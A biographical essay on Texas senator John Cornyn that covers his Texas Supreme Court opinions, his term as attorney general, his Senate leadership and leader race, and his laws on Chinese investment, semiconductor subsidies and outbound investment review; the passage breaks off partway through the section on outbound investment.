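# John Cornyn: A Career from the Texas Courts to the US Senate

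## Judge and attorney general in Texas, 1985–2002

John Cornyn (born February 2, 1952) is an American politician and former judge who has represented Texas in the United States Senate since December 2002. A Republican, he is the state's senior (longer-serving) senator. From 2013 to 2019 he was the Republican whip, the party's second-ranking leader in the Senate, who counts votes and persuades colleagues to support the party's position. His later lawmaking centered on Chinese investment, semiconductors and then artificial intelligence. In May 2026 he lost to Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, in a primary runoff, which is held in Texas between the top two candidates when nobody wins a majority in a party's primary. Cornyn gave his farewell speech on December 3, 2026, and James Talarico, a Democrat, will take over the seat in January 2027.

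Cornyn was a lawyer and judge before he was a legislator. He earned a law degree from St. Mary's University in San Antonio in 1977 and a master's degree in law from the University of Virginia in 1995, when he had been a judge for ten years.

### An elected judge

Texas chooses its judges in partisan elections. Candidates run in party primaries, appear on the November ballot under a party label and raise campaign money. Cornyn became judge of the 37th District Court, a trial court in San Antonio, in January 1985. He won a seat on the Texas Supreme Court as a Republican in 1990 and joined the court in January 1991. He won a second six-year term in 1996 but left the court in October 1997, less than a year into that term.

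Political control of the court changed in those years. Domino (2014), in *The Jurisprudence of Texas Supreme Court Justice Robert A. "Bob" Gammage*, describes the 1990s as a revolution in which conservative Republicans took over a state judiciary that liberal and moderate Democrats had dominated. Judicial campaigns cost a million dollars or more, and candidates faced pressure to make promises and run attack ads. Gammage, a Democrat who won his seat in the same year as Cornyn, resigned in 1995 to draw attention to the influence of big contributors. But in two large cases for which Cornyn wrote the court's opinion, party affiliation did not reliably predict the justices' votes.

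### The sodomy law: *State v. Morales*

Section 21.06 of the Texas Penal Code made oral or anal sex between people of the same sex a Class C misdemeanor, which carries a fine but no jail term. Five Texans, including Linda Morales, sued to overturn it. They argued that the law branded them as criminals for private conduct, narrowed their job prospects and encouraged hate crimes. A trial court declared the law unconstitutional and barred the state from enforcing it. An appeals court in Austin upheld that judgment, holding that the law violated a right of privacy under the Texas Constitution.

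On January 12, 1994, the Supreme Court voted five to four to order the case dismissed. Writing for the majority in *The State of Texas v. Linda Morales*, Cornyn (1994) held that no civil court in Texas had jurisdiction to decide the plaintiffs' question. The court did not decide whether the law was valid.

Cornyn's argument starts from the unusual fact that Texas has two courts of last resort, the Supreme Court for civil cases and the Court of Criminal Appeals for criminal ones. People usually challenge a criminal law in a criminal case, where the accused can argue that the statute is void. A civil court may block an unconstitutional criminal statute if enforcing it threatens irreparable harm to property rights. It may also act when a noncriminal rule or policy applies the statute unconstitutionally and threatens irreparable harm to property or personal rights. His example was a 1969 case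 in which Fort Worth students sought an injunction against a school district rule barring certain clubs. The district had adopted the rule to carry out a criminal statute.

The Morales plaintiffs challenged the statute itself. They did not dispute the attorney general's contention that the state had never enforced it against private, consensual acts between adults and in all probability never would. Cornyn reasoned that without a threat of enforcement, an injunction would have nothing to prevent. None of the five plaintiffs had identified a specific job they had lost or missed because of the law.

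But a law nobody enforces never reaches a criminal court, so nobody can test it there either. Cornyn wrote that the majority was "sympathetic" to this problem, but he held that the lack of another remedy does not by itself give a civil court jurisdiction. He also worried that if civil courts began ruling on criminal statutes, the state's two high courts could give opposite answers about the same law.

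Gammage wrote the dissent, arguing that courts of equity, which deal in injunctions, had always asked whether a person faced irreparable harm and had no adequate remedy elsewhere, even when no property was at stake. He relied on an 1894 decision about a cemetery, in which the court had allowed a challenge to an Austin ordinance because the injured party could not challenge it in criminal court. Cornyn replied that the cemetery's owner had at least faced possible prosecution. He also argued that Gammage's test would not limit civil courts' jurisdiction as it was supposed to, because any unconstitutional statute harms somebody's personal rights, so proving a law unconstitutional would always give a civil court jurisdiction over it. That is a real logical difficulty, but the objection does not help people living under a law they cannot challenge. Two Democrats sided with Cornyn and two fellow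 Republicans, while the Republican chief justice, Thomas Phillips, joined Gammage and two other Democrats.

The law had effects even when nobody prosecuted under it. The Texas Observer (1994) recalled that the Dallas police had cited it when they denied a job to Mica England, a lesbian. England sued over the hiring policy and won in the Austin appeals court, and the Supreme Court dismissed the city's appeal on a procedural point. Cornyn distinguished her case as one involving a concrete injury. Garbarino (1994) noted in *Homosexuality and Texas Law* that people at hearings on public school health textbooks also used the statute to argue for removing every reference to homosexuality except as illegal conduct.

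Texas's sodomy law ended through a criminal case, the route Cornyn had described. In 1998 sheriff's deputies in the Houston area arrested two men in a private home, the kind of enforcement the state had called improbable. An appeals court took up the men's case in 2000. Its opinion, published on the state judiciary's website, Texas Courts, lists the Morales privacy ruling as reversed "on other grounds". The US Supreme Court struck down the law on June 26, 2003, after Cornyn had left Texas government. PBS's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Texas Sodomy Law* (2003) quotes Justice Anthony Kennedy's finding that the law "demeans the lives of homosexual persons".

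### School finance: *Edgewood v. Meno*

Cornyn also wrote the opinion that upheld the state's school finance system in January 1995. The Texas Constitution requires the legislature to provide "an efficient system of public free schools". But schools depended heavily on local property taxes, and in 1989 the richest district had more than $14 million of taxable property per student while the poorest had about $20,000. The court struck the system down that year and then rejected two replacements. In 1993 the legislature tried again with Senate Bill 7.

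The bill funded schools in two tiers. In the first, a district that taxed property at 86 cents per $100 of value was entitled to a basic $2,300 per student, subject to adjustments, and the state made up any shortfall. In the second, the state guaranteed $20.55 per "weighted" student for each further cent of tax, up to a rate of $1.50. The weighting allowed for some students costing more to teach. The bill also introduced a cap on wealth, under which no district could keep a tax base of more than $280,000 per student. A district above the cap could merge with another, give up territory, pool its tax base, pay to educate students from elsewhere or, in effect, hand the surplus revenue to the state. The legislature gave the richest districts three years to adjust.

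Poor districts sued because the bill did too little for them, and rich districts sued over how it raised the money. Much of the case depended on the meaning of "efficient". The trial judge had taken it to mean that equal tax rates must bring in substantially equal money at every level of spending. Cornyn (1995) rejected that reading in *Edgewood v. Meno*. He pointed out that it would let the legislature satisfy the constitution by limiting every district to $500 per student, even if a proper education cost $3,500. He held that the duty of equal access extended only to the money needed for a "general diffusion of knowledge", a phrase from the constitution that the legislature had equated with an accredited education.

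Cornyn's ruling rested on the tax rates districts needed to fund an accredited education, which cost about $3,500 per weighted student. Poor districts could raise that with a rate of about $1.31 and rich ones with about $1.22, and he held that a nine-cent difference did not make the system unconstitutional. The poor districts instead compared revenue at the full $1.50 rate. At that rate, each extra cent gave the wealthiest districts $28.00 per student against the guaranteed $20.55. Over 64 cents, and with other unequalized funds, the gap grew to as much as $600. Cornyn considered that gap irrelevant because every district could reach the required level at a lower rate. He also noted that the ratio of wealth between the richest and poorest districts had fallen from 700 to 1 to 28 to 1.

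Eight of the nine justices agreed that, on the evidence before them, the legislature had met its duty to provide an efficient system, so the 5–4 split reported in *Texas Supreme Court Upholds Finance System* (Harp, 1995) understates their agreement. Three Republicans, Nathan Hecht, Craig Enoch and Priscilla Owen, withheld their votes only from the part of the decision that rejected the rich districts' objections to the cap and to the state's reliance on local revenue. Only Phillips and three Democrats joined Cornyn on that part.

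In her dissent, Justice Rose Spector argued, as Harp reported, that the court had "come full circle" and now accepted a premise it had rejected in 1989, that the state does its duty by giving most children very little and a favored few the best. IDRA (1995), an education group, responded to the ruling by declaring its support for "a truly equitable funding system". Cornyn upheld the law but called the system "minimally acceptable" and wrote that Texas "can and must do better". He stressed that the complaint about school buildings had failed only for lack of evidence, and that spending considered optional then might later become constitutionally necessary. School finance was back in court by 2001.

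Cornyn appealed to judicial restraint in both opinions. He closed his Morales opinion by stressing the judiciary's "self-restraint", and in Edgewood he described the court's role as "one of restraint" and left the policy to the legislature. The principle did not always favor conservatives, since it kept a sodomy law in place in Morales but a year later, in Edgewood, helped to save a scheme that took tax revenue from rich school districts.

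### Attorney general

Texas voters elect the attorney general, the state's chief civil lawyer, separately from the governor. The office defends state laws and agencies in court, enforces consumer protection laws, collects child support and, when officials ask, issues formal opinions on what the law means. Local district and county attorneys handle most criminal prosecutions.

The attorney general's office came open in 1998, when Dan Morales, a Democrat, chose not to seek a third term. Cornyn finished second in the March Republican primary, with 32% of the vote to 38% for Barry Williamson, a member of the commission that regulates the state's oil and gas industry. He beat Williamson in the April runoff, 58% to 42%. In November he defeated Jim Mattox, a Democrat who had previously held the office for eight years, by 54% to 44%. Cornyn was the first Republican elected attorney general of Texas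 since Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War.

Much of Cornyn's work as attorney general had little to do with politics. One opinion from his tenure concluded that a board member could not fix a violation of the nepotism law by abstaining from the decision to hire her spouse. Another concluded that a river authority could not force owners of septic tanks to connect to its sewers. Cornyn also investigated fraudulent claims on the public health insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid, and in 1999 the office gained its first solicitor general, a lawyer who specializes in appeals. In 2001, an appeals court applied the jurisdictional test from *Morales*, his earlier opinion on the sodomy law, in a case to which he was a party. The case, *Cornyn v. Akin*, was a dispute over gaming machines, and the court found that the plaintiffs had failed to meet one of the test's two requirements.

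Cornyn's main technology initiative was the Texas Internet Bureau, which he set up in September 2000 to fight cybercrime, including consumer fraud, hacking and the sexual exploitation of children online. An $800,000 grant from Governor George W. Bush's office funded it. Cornyn's record in Texas shows no interest in technology beyond consumer protection and crime, and no sign of his later work on semiconductors or artificial intelligence.

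The sharpest criticism of his tenure concerned Tulia, a small town in the Texas Panhandle. On July 23, 1999, officers arrested 47 people there (46 in some accounts), most of them Black, on charges of dealing cocaine. The cases rested on the word of Tom Coleman, an agent who had spent 18 months undercover for a regional drug task force. Coleman had made no audio or video recordings, no second officer corroborated his account, and officers found no drugs in the raid. His testimony was nonetheless crucial to 38 convictions. Coleman received an award as the state's officer of the year, and a photograph from the time shows him with Cornyn.

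Civil rights groups faulted Cornyn for failing to investigate the arrests promptly. By early September 2002, three years after the raid and two months before the Senate election in which he was a candidate, he had announced that his office would look into them. The attorney general's small role in local prosecutions may explain part of the delay, but Cornyn had no more power over them in 2002 than in 1999. After he left for Washington, the state held hearings on Coleman's evidence in 2003, Governor Rick Perry pardoned 35 of the defendants, and a Lubbock jury convicted Coleman of perjury in January 2005.

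## Senate committees, party leadership and the leadership race, 2002–2024

Cornyn was still attorney general when he ran for the Senate seat that Phil Gramm, a Republican, gave up in 2002. President Bush endorsed him, and he won the Republican primary with 77% of the vote. The Democratic nominee was Ron Kirk, a former mayor of Dallas who was well connected in the city's business community. Kirk opposed Bush's nomination of Priscilla Owen, Cornyn's former colleague on the Texas Supreme Court, to a federal appeals court. Critics attacked Cornyn for taking campaign money from Enron, the Houston energy company that had collapsed the year before. Some late polls showed the race almost even, but Cornyn won 55.3% to 43.3%. Gramm left early, so Cornyn took office on December 2, 2002, a month before the new Congress met. He was reelected in 2008 against Rick Noriega, in 2014 against David Alameel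 and in 2020 against MJ Hegar, the closest of his four Senate victories.

### Judiciary, Finance and Intelligence

Cornyn never chaired a full legislative committee, but he sat on three that senators compete to join. He served on the Judiciary Committee from his first year. It examines nominees for federal judgeships before the full Senate votes on them, and it writes immigration and criminal law. The congressional directory on GovInfo (2003) lists Cornyn as chairman of the subcommittee on the Constitution, civil rights and property rights. In the next Congress he chaired the immigration subcommittee. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Immigration, Border Security and Citizenship* lists its responsibilities as immigration, citizenship and refugee laws and oversight of the agencies that enforce them. He led that subcommittee again in 2019–20 and from 2025. Two lawyers who served as chief counsel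 on his subcommittees, James Ho and Reed O'Connor, later became federal judges in Texas.

Cornyn continued to speak of judicial restraint in the Senate, as he had on the bench. He voted to confirm John Roberts and Samuel Alito to the US Supreme Court and opposed Sonia Sotomayor in 2009, saying that she might rule "from a liberal, activist perspective". In 2005 he publicly wondered whether anger at judges who made political decisions had contributed to recent courthouse violence. After wide criticism, he said that people had taken the remark out of context and that he regretted it. He spent weeks in the 2007 negotiations over an immigration reform bill and got into a shouting match with John McCain, a fellow Republican, over how many court appeals illegal immigrants should have. Cornyn complained that McCain had turned up only on the last day.

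The Finance Committee oversees taxes, trade, Medicare, Medicaid, Social Security and welfare. Cornyn joined it in 2009, after two Republican members lost re-election and left seats open, according to The Hill's *Enzi, Cornyn get coveted Finance seats*. He became chairman of its trade subcommittee in 2019, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Grassley, Wyden Announce Expected Finance Committee Subcommittee Membership* (2019), and became chairman again in 2025. The subcommittee oversees the trade work of the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative, who negotiates trade agreements.

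Members of the Senate Intelligence Committee oversee the country's intelligence agencies and receive classified briefings on foreign threats that most senators do not. The committee's *115th Congress (2017-2018)* lists Cornyn last among the Republicans, the usual place for a new member. In 2017 he introduced FIRRMA, a bill to widen federal reviews of foreign investment. His committee seats gave him access to classified information about China and a say over trade with it.

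### From campaign chairman to whip

Cornyn rose through the party at the same time, joining the team of deputy whips after one year in the Senate. In December 2006 his colleagues chose him as vice chairman of the Senate Republican Conference, the group of all Republican senators. From 2009 to 2013 he chaired the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which recruits candidates and raises money for them.

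His two election cycles there had mixed results. In 2010 Republicans held all 18 seats they were defending and gained six more, helped by the conservative Tea Party movement. Cornyn courted Wall Street donors that year while President Barack Obama was pursuing tighter financial regulation. In 2012 the party lost two seats. His later boast that Republicans "shrunk Democrats' majority by five seats" on his watch is accurate if it includes the January 2010 special election in Massachusetts.

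Republican senators elected Cornyn minority whip in November 2012, and he became majority whip in January 2015 after the party won control of the Senate. A whip cannot order senators to vote a certain way. Cornyn, who worked under Republican leader Mitch McConnell, kept senators' support by attending to their individual needs and interests, according to The Texas Tribune's *John Cornyn spent years preparing to run for Senate majority leader* (2024).

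The attempt to repeal the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law, tested that method in July 2017. Republicans had 52 of the 100 seats and no Democratic support. They used a budget procedure that avoids the usual need for 60 votes, and Vice President Mike Pence could break a tie, so they could lose two of their own and still win. On July 25, two Republicans, Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski, voted against opening debate, and Pence broke the tie to open it, 51 to 50.

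But some of the senators who had agreed to a debate disagreed about what to pass. A full replacement for the law failed that night, 43 to 57, with nine Republicans against it. A partial repeal failed the next day, 45 to 55, with seven against. The leaders then proposed a much smaller bill, which would have done little more than end the penalty for going without insurance. Early on July 28 McCain, who had voted to open debate, joined Collins and Murkowski in opposing the bill, and it failed 49 to 51. Cornyn and the other leaders had come within one vote by removing most of what divided their colleagues, and they had no smaller bill left to offer. That December all 51 Republicans present voted for President Donald Trump's tax cuts, which passed 51 to 48.

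Cornyn stepped down as whip in January 2019 because Senate Republicans limit their leaders to three two-year terms in a post. The limit did not apply to McConnell, who stayed on as Republican leader, so Cornyn had no higher post to move into. John Thune of South Dakota took over as whip.

### Two Supreme Court vacancies

Justice Antonin Scalia died in February 2016, almost nine months before a presidential election. Cornyn, then majority whip, said that anyone Obama nominated would feel like a piñata. When Obama chose Merrick Garland, a federal appeals judge, Cornyn opposed even holding hearings. He argued that the president could nominate whomever he liked but the Senate had full authority over how to respond, and that voters deserved a say, which they would get if the next president filled the seat. The Senate never voted on Garland's nomination.

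Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg died in September 2020, less than seven weeks before an election. Cornyn supported holding a vote on Trump's nominee, Amy Coney Barrett, and voted for her when the Senate confirmed her that October. McConnell distinguished the case from 2016 by noting that different parties had held the White House and the Senate then, while Republicans held both in 2020. Cornyn's argument about the Senate's authority is consistent with both of his positions, but his argument about the voters is not, since it applied with more force in 2020, when the election was much closer.

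### The 2022 gun law

On May 24, 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. Kyrsten Sinema, a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked McConnell and Thune that day which Republicans might negotiate over guns. They sent her to Cornyn and Thom Tillis of North Carolina. Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had campaigned for gun control since the 2012 school shooting in his state. He joined them, and the four began work the day after the Uvalde shooting. The Senate was evenly split and the bill needed 60 votes, so Democrats needed the support of ten Republicans. By June 12, ten senators from each party had agreed on an outline.

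The agreement depended largely on leaving out gun restrictions that Cornyn opposed. He refused to raise the minimum age for buying a semi-automatic rifle to 21 or to ban high-capacity magazines, both of which the Democratic-controlled House had voted to do. He also refused a ban on assault weapons, background checks on all gun sales and a mandatory waiting period. On June 16 he walked out of the talks with two disputes unresolved.

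One dispute was over red flag laws, which let a court temporarily take guns from someone it considers dangerous. The final bill offered states $750 million over five years for crisis programs. A state did not have to adopt a red flag law, but could spend its share on one if the law guaranteed a hearing and a right to counsel, or on other programs, such as drug courts or mental health courts.

The other was over the "boyfriend loophole". Federal law barred people from having guns if they had been violent toward a spouse or a partner they lived with, but it did not cover violence toward other romantic partners. The bill extended the ban to those cases, but only for future convictions, and an offender with no further violent crimes could have guns again after five years.

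The Bipartisan Safer Communities Act also added juvenile records to background checks on buyers under 21, a provision that expires in 2032, and clarified which sellers need a federal license. It set prison terms of up to 15 years for gun trafficking and for buying a gun on behalf of someone barred from having one. It also provided large sums for school safety and mental health services. The Senate passed the act on June 23 by 65 votes to 33, with 15 Republicans in favor, and President Joe Biden signed it two days later. It was the first major federal gun law since 1994. In the months that followed, the stricter checks blocked 119 sales to buyers under 21.

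Delegates at the Texas Republican convention booed Cornyn while the bill was still being negotiated, and the party adopted a resolution condemning his role in the talks. The Republican Party of Collin County, north of Dallas, censured him. The law was still an issue in his 2026 primary. The same work improved his standing in Washington. The Center for Effective Lawmaking, a nonpartisan university project, ranked him the most effective Republican senator of the 2021–23 Congress, in which he also helped to pass the CHIPS and Science Act on semiconductors.

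### The race to succeed McConnell

McConnell announced on February 28, 2024 that he would step down as leader after the November elections. He had led Senate Republicans since 2007, longer than any other Senate party leader of either party. Cornyn became the first candidate to enter the race on February 29. Thune followed in March, and Rick Scott of Florida, who had challenged McConnell in 2022 and won ten votes, entered in May.

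Cornyn had been close to McConnell for years, but he campaigned against McConnell's way of running the Senate. "I believe the Senate is broken", he wrote in the statement printed in NBC DFW's *Sen. John Cornyn running to succeed leader McConnell*. He promised to give committees back their role, pass spending bills through the regular process, and end "backroom deals" and votes on bills nobody had time to read. He told reporters that a leader "is not a dictator" and should be "more of a facilitator", according to The Texas Tribune's *John Cornyn announces he’s running for Senate GOP leader* (2024). He was also open to term limits for the leader, which McConnell opposed.

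Cornyn's other argument was his fundraising. He had raised more than $414 million since joining the Senate, including nearly $33 million in the 2024 election cycle, with over $500,000 of that for Ted Cruz, the other Texas senator. None of this set him far apart from Thune, who had also raised about $33 million that cycle and attended more than 200 campaign events. Thune and Scott made promises similar to Cornyn's about opening up the Senate. Thune was also the sitting whip and had chaired a standing committee, Commerce.

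Trump did not endorse a candidate. Both Cornyn and Thune had criticized him after he left office in 2021. Cornyn said in 2023 that Trump's "time has passed him by" and endorsed him only in January 2024, after Trump won the New Hampshire primary. By November, Cornyn was promising to keep senators in Washington through weekends to confirm Trump's cabinet. He also accepted Trump's demand for recess appointments, which a president makes without a Senate vote while the chamber is away. Elon Musk, Tucker Carlson and other well-known Trump supporters campaigned for Scott. In Texas, the Republican parties of Dallas and Tarrant counties publicly opposed Cornyn. Ken Paxton, the state attorney general, called him "anti-Trump, anti-gun", and Cornyn replied, "Hard to run from prison, Ken", referring to Paxton's indictment for securities fraud.

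The 53 Republicans who would serve in the next Senate met behind closed doors on November 13. Less than an hour earlier, Cruz had announced that he would vote for Scott. A candidate needed 27 votes to win, and if nobody reached that number, the last-placed candidate dropped out. In one account of the first ballot, Thune received 23 votes, Cornyn 15 and Scott 13, with two write-in votes. NewsNation's *South Dakota Republican John Thune elected Senate majority leader* gives Thune 25 and the other two the same totals. Thune then beat Cornyn 29 to 24. The Los Angeles Times' *Republican John Thune of South Dakota is elected the next Senate majority* (2024) attributes that count to people who described the private meeting anonymously to reporters.

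On either count, Cornyn gained nine votes between the ballots, while Thune gained six or four. Cornyn therefore lost the race mainly in the first round, which left him 12 votes short of winning and Thune at most four short. Only Josh Hawley of Missouri had openly backed Cornyn, so public endorsements had been a poor guide to his support.

OPB's *Republicans choose John Thune as next Senate majority leader* (2024) attributes the result to Thune's experience and his long relationships with colleagues. That is plausible, but Cornyn had both too, and because the ballot was secret, nobody can check how individual senators voted or why. Even Cruz would not say whether he had switched to Cornyn in the second round. The hostility of Texas activists probably mattered less, because they had no vote and many disliked Thune too. The Texas Tribune's *John Cornyn loses longtime bid to be next Senate majority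 leader* (2024) calls the defeat a major setback and notes that Cornyn's approval among Texas Republicans had fallen since his years as whip.

Cornyn congratulated the winners and went back to committee work. He kept his seats on the Judiciary, Finance and Intelligence committees for the Congress that began in January 2025, and his office announced that he would also join Foreign Relations and Budget.

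## Laws on Chinese investment and semiconductors, 2017–2025

In the fall of 2016 Cornyn, then majority whip, asked an aide, David Hanke, to look for gaps in how the federal government screens foreign investment. The work led to a 2018 law on Chinese investment in American companies. Cornyn later helped write laws that subsidized American chip factories and, in 2025, one that restricted American investment in Chinese technology.

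### Foreign stakes in American companies: FIRRMA

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a federal panel, chaired by the treasury secretary, that reviews foreign investments in American businesses for national security risks. The president can block a deal that poses such a risk. Until 2018 the panel's authority largely depended on whether a foreign investor would gain control of an American business. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Hanke (2021) described two ways around that limit.

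A Chinese-backed fund could buy a minority stake in a startup, sit on its board and see its unpublished technical work without controlling the company. Many startups were working on technology too new for export controls to cover. A Defense Department study found that Chinese investors took part in 10% to 16% of all venture capital deals from 2015 to 2017, in fields such as artificial intelligence, robotics and gene editing.

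China also obtained American technology through joint ventures abroad, by pressing American manufacturers to form companies with Chinese partners and share their technology. CFIUS had nothing to review because nobody had bought an American business, and the Commerce Department had already lifted export controls on some older technology, including earlier generations of semiconductors. Cornyn (2018) argued in *China*, a Senate speech, that such ventures gave away more than theft did because the partner learned how to make the product, which a company with stolen blueprints may still not know.

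Cornyn previewed his bill in a 2017 talk, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Foreign Investments and National Security*. He wanted a narrow bill that would not ban Chinese investment, name any country or require CFIUS to weigh economic benefits. He feared that last requirement would turn the panel into a tool of protectionism. A former diplomat asked whether anyone controlled American technology companies' investments in China. Cornyn answered that this was outside the scope of the bill and better left to trade negotiations. But the bill's joint venture clause already covered some of those investments, and he later wrote a law about them.

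Cornyn introduced the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) on November 8, 2017, with Dianne Feinstein of California as the lead Democratic cosponsor. The bill covered minority stakes and joint ventures. Hanke credits him with winning over Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin and other cabinet members after the executive branch at first held back.

American companies with large operations in China fought the joint venture clause, although it applied only where a foreign partner gained both intellectual property and know-how in a critical technology. Congress dropped the clause and instead told the Commerce Department to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" and control their export. The Senate had also voted to let CFIUS decide for itself which additional technologies were critical, but House negotiators removed that power.

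FIRRMA became law in August 2018 as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill, with the minority-stake provision intact. CFIUS can now review a stake that falls short of control under two conditions. The American business must work with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and the investor must gain access to private technical information, a board or observer seat, or a say in the business's decisions on those matters. Purely passive stakes remain exempt. The law also covers some real estate near sensitive sites, and it lengthened the first stage of a review from 30 days to 45. It made some filings mandatory, although Cornyn had said in 2017 that they would stay voluntary.

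Some conservatives had worried that the bill would discourage investment. In *FIRRMA*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Walters (2017) called for a "lighter touch". Walters approved of Cornyn's refusal to add economic tests, but warned that officials could stretch terms such as "critical materials" beyond security, and that other members of Congress might add unrelated provisions to a long bill. Walters wanted Congress, not regulators, to specify what was essential to national security.

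Congress left regulators to decide which technologies to control, and too few technology deals were reviewed as a result. By September 2021, according to Hanke, the Commerce Department had not controlled a single foundational technology. It had controlled one emerging technology on its own authority, a type of software for analyzing geographic images, and 36 others mostly through slow international agreements. CFIUS could review a minority stake in a technology company only if the technology was on the control lists, so a Chinese state company could still buy 10% of a machine learning startup and join its board without review. Hanke had helped draft the version that Congress weakened, but analysts at the Congressional Research Service had reached a similar conclusion. He thought the law worked well for infrastructure and personal data, and he noted that many allied countries had since created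 or expanded their own screening.

### Subsidies for chip factories

Cornyn's views on China drew wider attention in March 2020, when he told reporters that China was to blame for the coronavirus because of a culture in which people eat bats, snakes and dogs. He also wrongly blamed China for MERS and swine flu. Doctors first identified MERS in Saudi Arabia and the 2009 swine flu in North America. Asian American lawmakers and advocacy groups condemned his remarks as racist, and Cornyn replied that he was talking about China, not Asians.

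That June he and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the CHIPS for America Act. American companies led the world in chip design, but the share of chips manufactured in the United States had fallen from 37% in 1990 to 12%. The bill offered a 40% tax credit for spending on chip factories and equipment through 2024, falling to 30% in 2025 and 20% in 2026 before it phased out. The credit was refundable, so a company that spent $10 billion could receive $4 billion even if it owed no tax. The summary from Cornyn's office also lists $10 billion to match state and local incentives, $12 billion for research and $750 million for work with allied governments. Those sums roughly account for the $22.8 billion total in ITPro's *Lawmakers propose $22.8B in semiconductor funding*, so the tax credit would have been in addition to that total.

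The Senate voted 96 to 4 in July 2020 to add a version of the bill to the NDAA, which became law in January 2021. The final version dropped the tax credit and authorized grants without appropriating money for them. In June 2021 the Senate voted 68 to 32 for a broader bill on competition with China that included $52 billion for the program. The House did not pass its own version until February 2022. In *CHIPS for America Act*, a speech the day before the House vote, Cornyn (2022) complained that House Democrats had added climate aid, immigration changes and labor requirements.

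Cornyn also answered critics on the right. That morning a Wall Street Journal editorial, "The Be More Like China Act", had attacked both chambers' bills, pointing out that the Pentagon was already paying for advanced chips and that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) was already building a $12 billion plant in Arizona. Cornyn replied that the Pentagon program served only a few weapons systems, that a factory cost about 30% more to build in the United States than in Asia, and that TSMC was building in Arizona because it expected the $52 billion.

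His answer about the Pentagon is stronger than his answer about TSMC. The company had confirmed its Arizona plans in May 2020, a month before Cornyn introduced his bill, though it may have expected some federal help by then. The cost gap explains why companies built in Asia, but it does not show that taxpayers should make up the difference. Cornyn needed the security argument to justify that. In July 2020 he admitted, according to Breaking Defense, that subsidies were "a little bit uncomfortable" for people raised to believe in free markets. In *Semiconductors*, another floor speech, Cornyn (2023) distinguished propping up favored industries, as China does, from protecting a supply chain that the economy and the military cannot do without.

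The Senate passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which funded the program, on July 27, 2022, by 64 votes to 33. Cornyn was one of 17 Republicans who voted for it. President Biden signed it on August 9. The act provided about $52.7 billion and restored a tax credit at a rate of 25%.

Cornyn soon objected to how the administration used the money. The Commerce Department required companies seeking large grants to submit a plan for their workers' access to childcare. In March 2023 he said that Congress had neither written nor debated such a condition, and he feared it would be the first of many, though he still praised Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo as a good partner. Free-market critics could have cited the dispute as evidence that a government that pays for factories will be tempted to attach conditions. By 2026 Cornyn was accusing the Biden administration of having "hijacked" the program for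 its diversity agenda.

In December 2024 the Commerce Department finalized several large awards for Texas, including up to $4.745 billion for Samsung's plants in Taylor and Austin, up to $1.61 billion for Texas Instruments and up to $406 million for GlobalWafers, which makes the silicon discs that chipmakers use. The companies receive the money in stages as they meet agreed targets. Samsung and Texas Instruments had announced their new Texas plants in November 2021, after the Senate voted for the $52 billion but before Congress had approved it, so one cannot tell from the awards how much they would have built without federal money.

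Cornyn (2026), in *CHIPS Act will help America win the AI race with China*, a July op-ed for the Dallas Morning News, gave several figures for the laws' success. His $40 billion for manufacturing and $13 billion for research and training are close to the actual $39 billion and $13.2 billion. The $1.6 billion for Texas Instruments is right, but the award also covers a plant in Utah. Other figures are weaker:

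- He wrote that the United States makes only 12% of the world's chips "today", the same figure he had used in July 2020, so it cannot show any effect of the laws.
- He contrasted Taiwan's 90% share of the most advanced chips with America's former share of nearly 40% of all chips, which are different measures.
- In a June speech he credited the laws with more than 42,000 semiconductor jobs in Texas. That is the state's whole semiconductor workforce, and Texas was already a leader in the industry before the grants.

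His reasons for supporting the laws had changed as well. In February 2022 he first cited the pandemic, when Texans found empty car lots and could not buy computers for children studying at home. He told the Senate that each interceptor in Israel's Iron Dome missile defense system contained 750 chips. He also warned that China might invade Taiwan, which he said made 63% of the world's semiconductors. He did not mention artificial intelligence then, and in March 2023 he mentioned it only in passing, alongside quantum computing and 5G.

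By June 2026, AI was central to Cornyn's case. In a speech excerpted in his office's *Cornyn Hails CHIPS Successes, Texas Semiconductor Boom* (2026), he said the country needed advanced chips to supply data centers and train the AI that would shape weapons and industry. The op-ed went further and predicted that whoever could make powerful chips quickly and at a reasonable price would dominate AI. In both 2022 and 2026, he cited the danger to Taiwan and drew a comparison with the Strait of Hormuz. In 2022 he recalled the Soviet threat to oil shipments there in 1980, and in 2026 he could point to Iran's recent disruption of the same route.

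Cornyn called the chips laws "fortuitous" investments in the infrastructure for AI. AI had not been his main reason for passing them, although it had been part of his case against Chinese investment since 2017. The AI argument applies better to some Texas plants than to others. Texas Instruments mainly makes simpler chips for cars, machinery and electronics, which would help more in another shortage like the one in 2021 than in a race to train AI models.

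### American money in China: the COINS Act

After Congress dropped the joint venture clause from FIRRMA, American companies and funds could still finance Chinese technology firms and share expertise with them. Bob Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat, introduced the first Senate bill to address this, *To require reviews of United States investment in foreign countries* (2021), with Cornyn as one of five cosponsors. It would have set up a government review of certain investments abroad, much as CFIUS reviews foreign investments at home. In June 2022 the two senators proposed a compromise version for the chips law, according to Sidley's *Senators Introduce Compromise Proposal Regarding Review of Outbound Investment* (2022). The final law did not include it. They and the Democratic leaders of both chambers then asked Biden to act on his own, and in August 2023 he ordered the Treasury to restrict investment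 in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI.

The next president can revoke an executive order, so Cornyn kept pursuing a law. On July 25, 2023, the Senate voted 91 to 6 for an amendment that required investors only to notify the government. The Washington Examiner's *Senate mostly unified on China provisions despite NDAA fights* lists Thom Tillis, who had cosponsored the stronger 2021 bill, among the six opponents.

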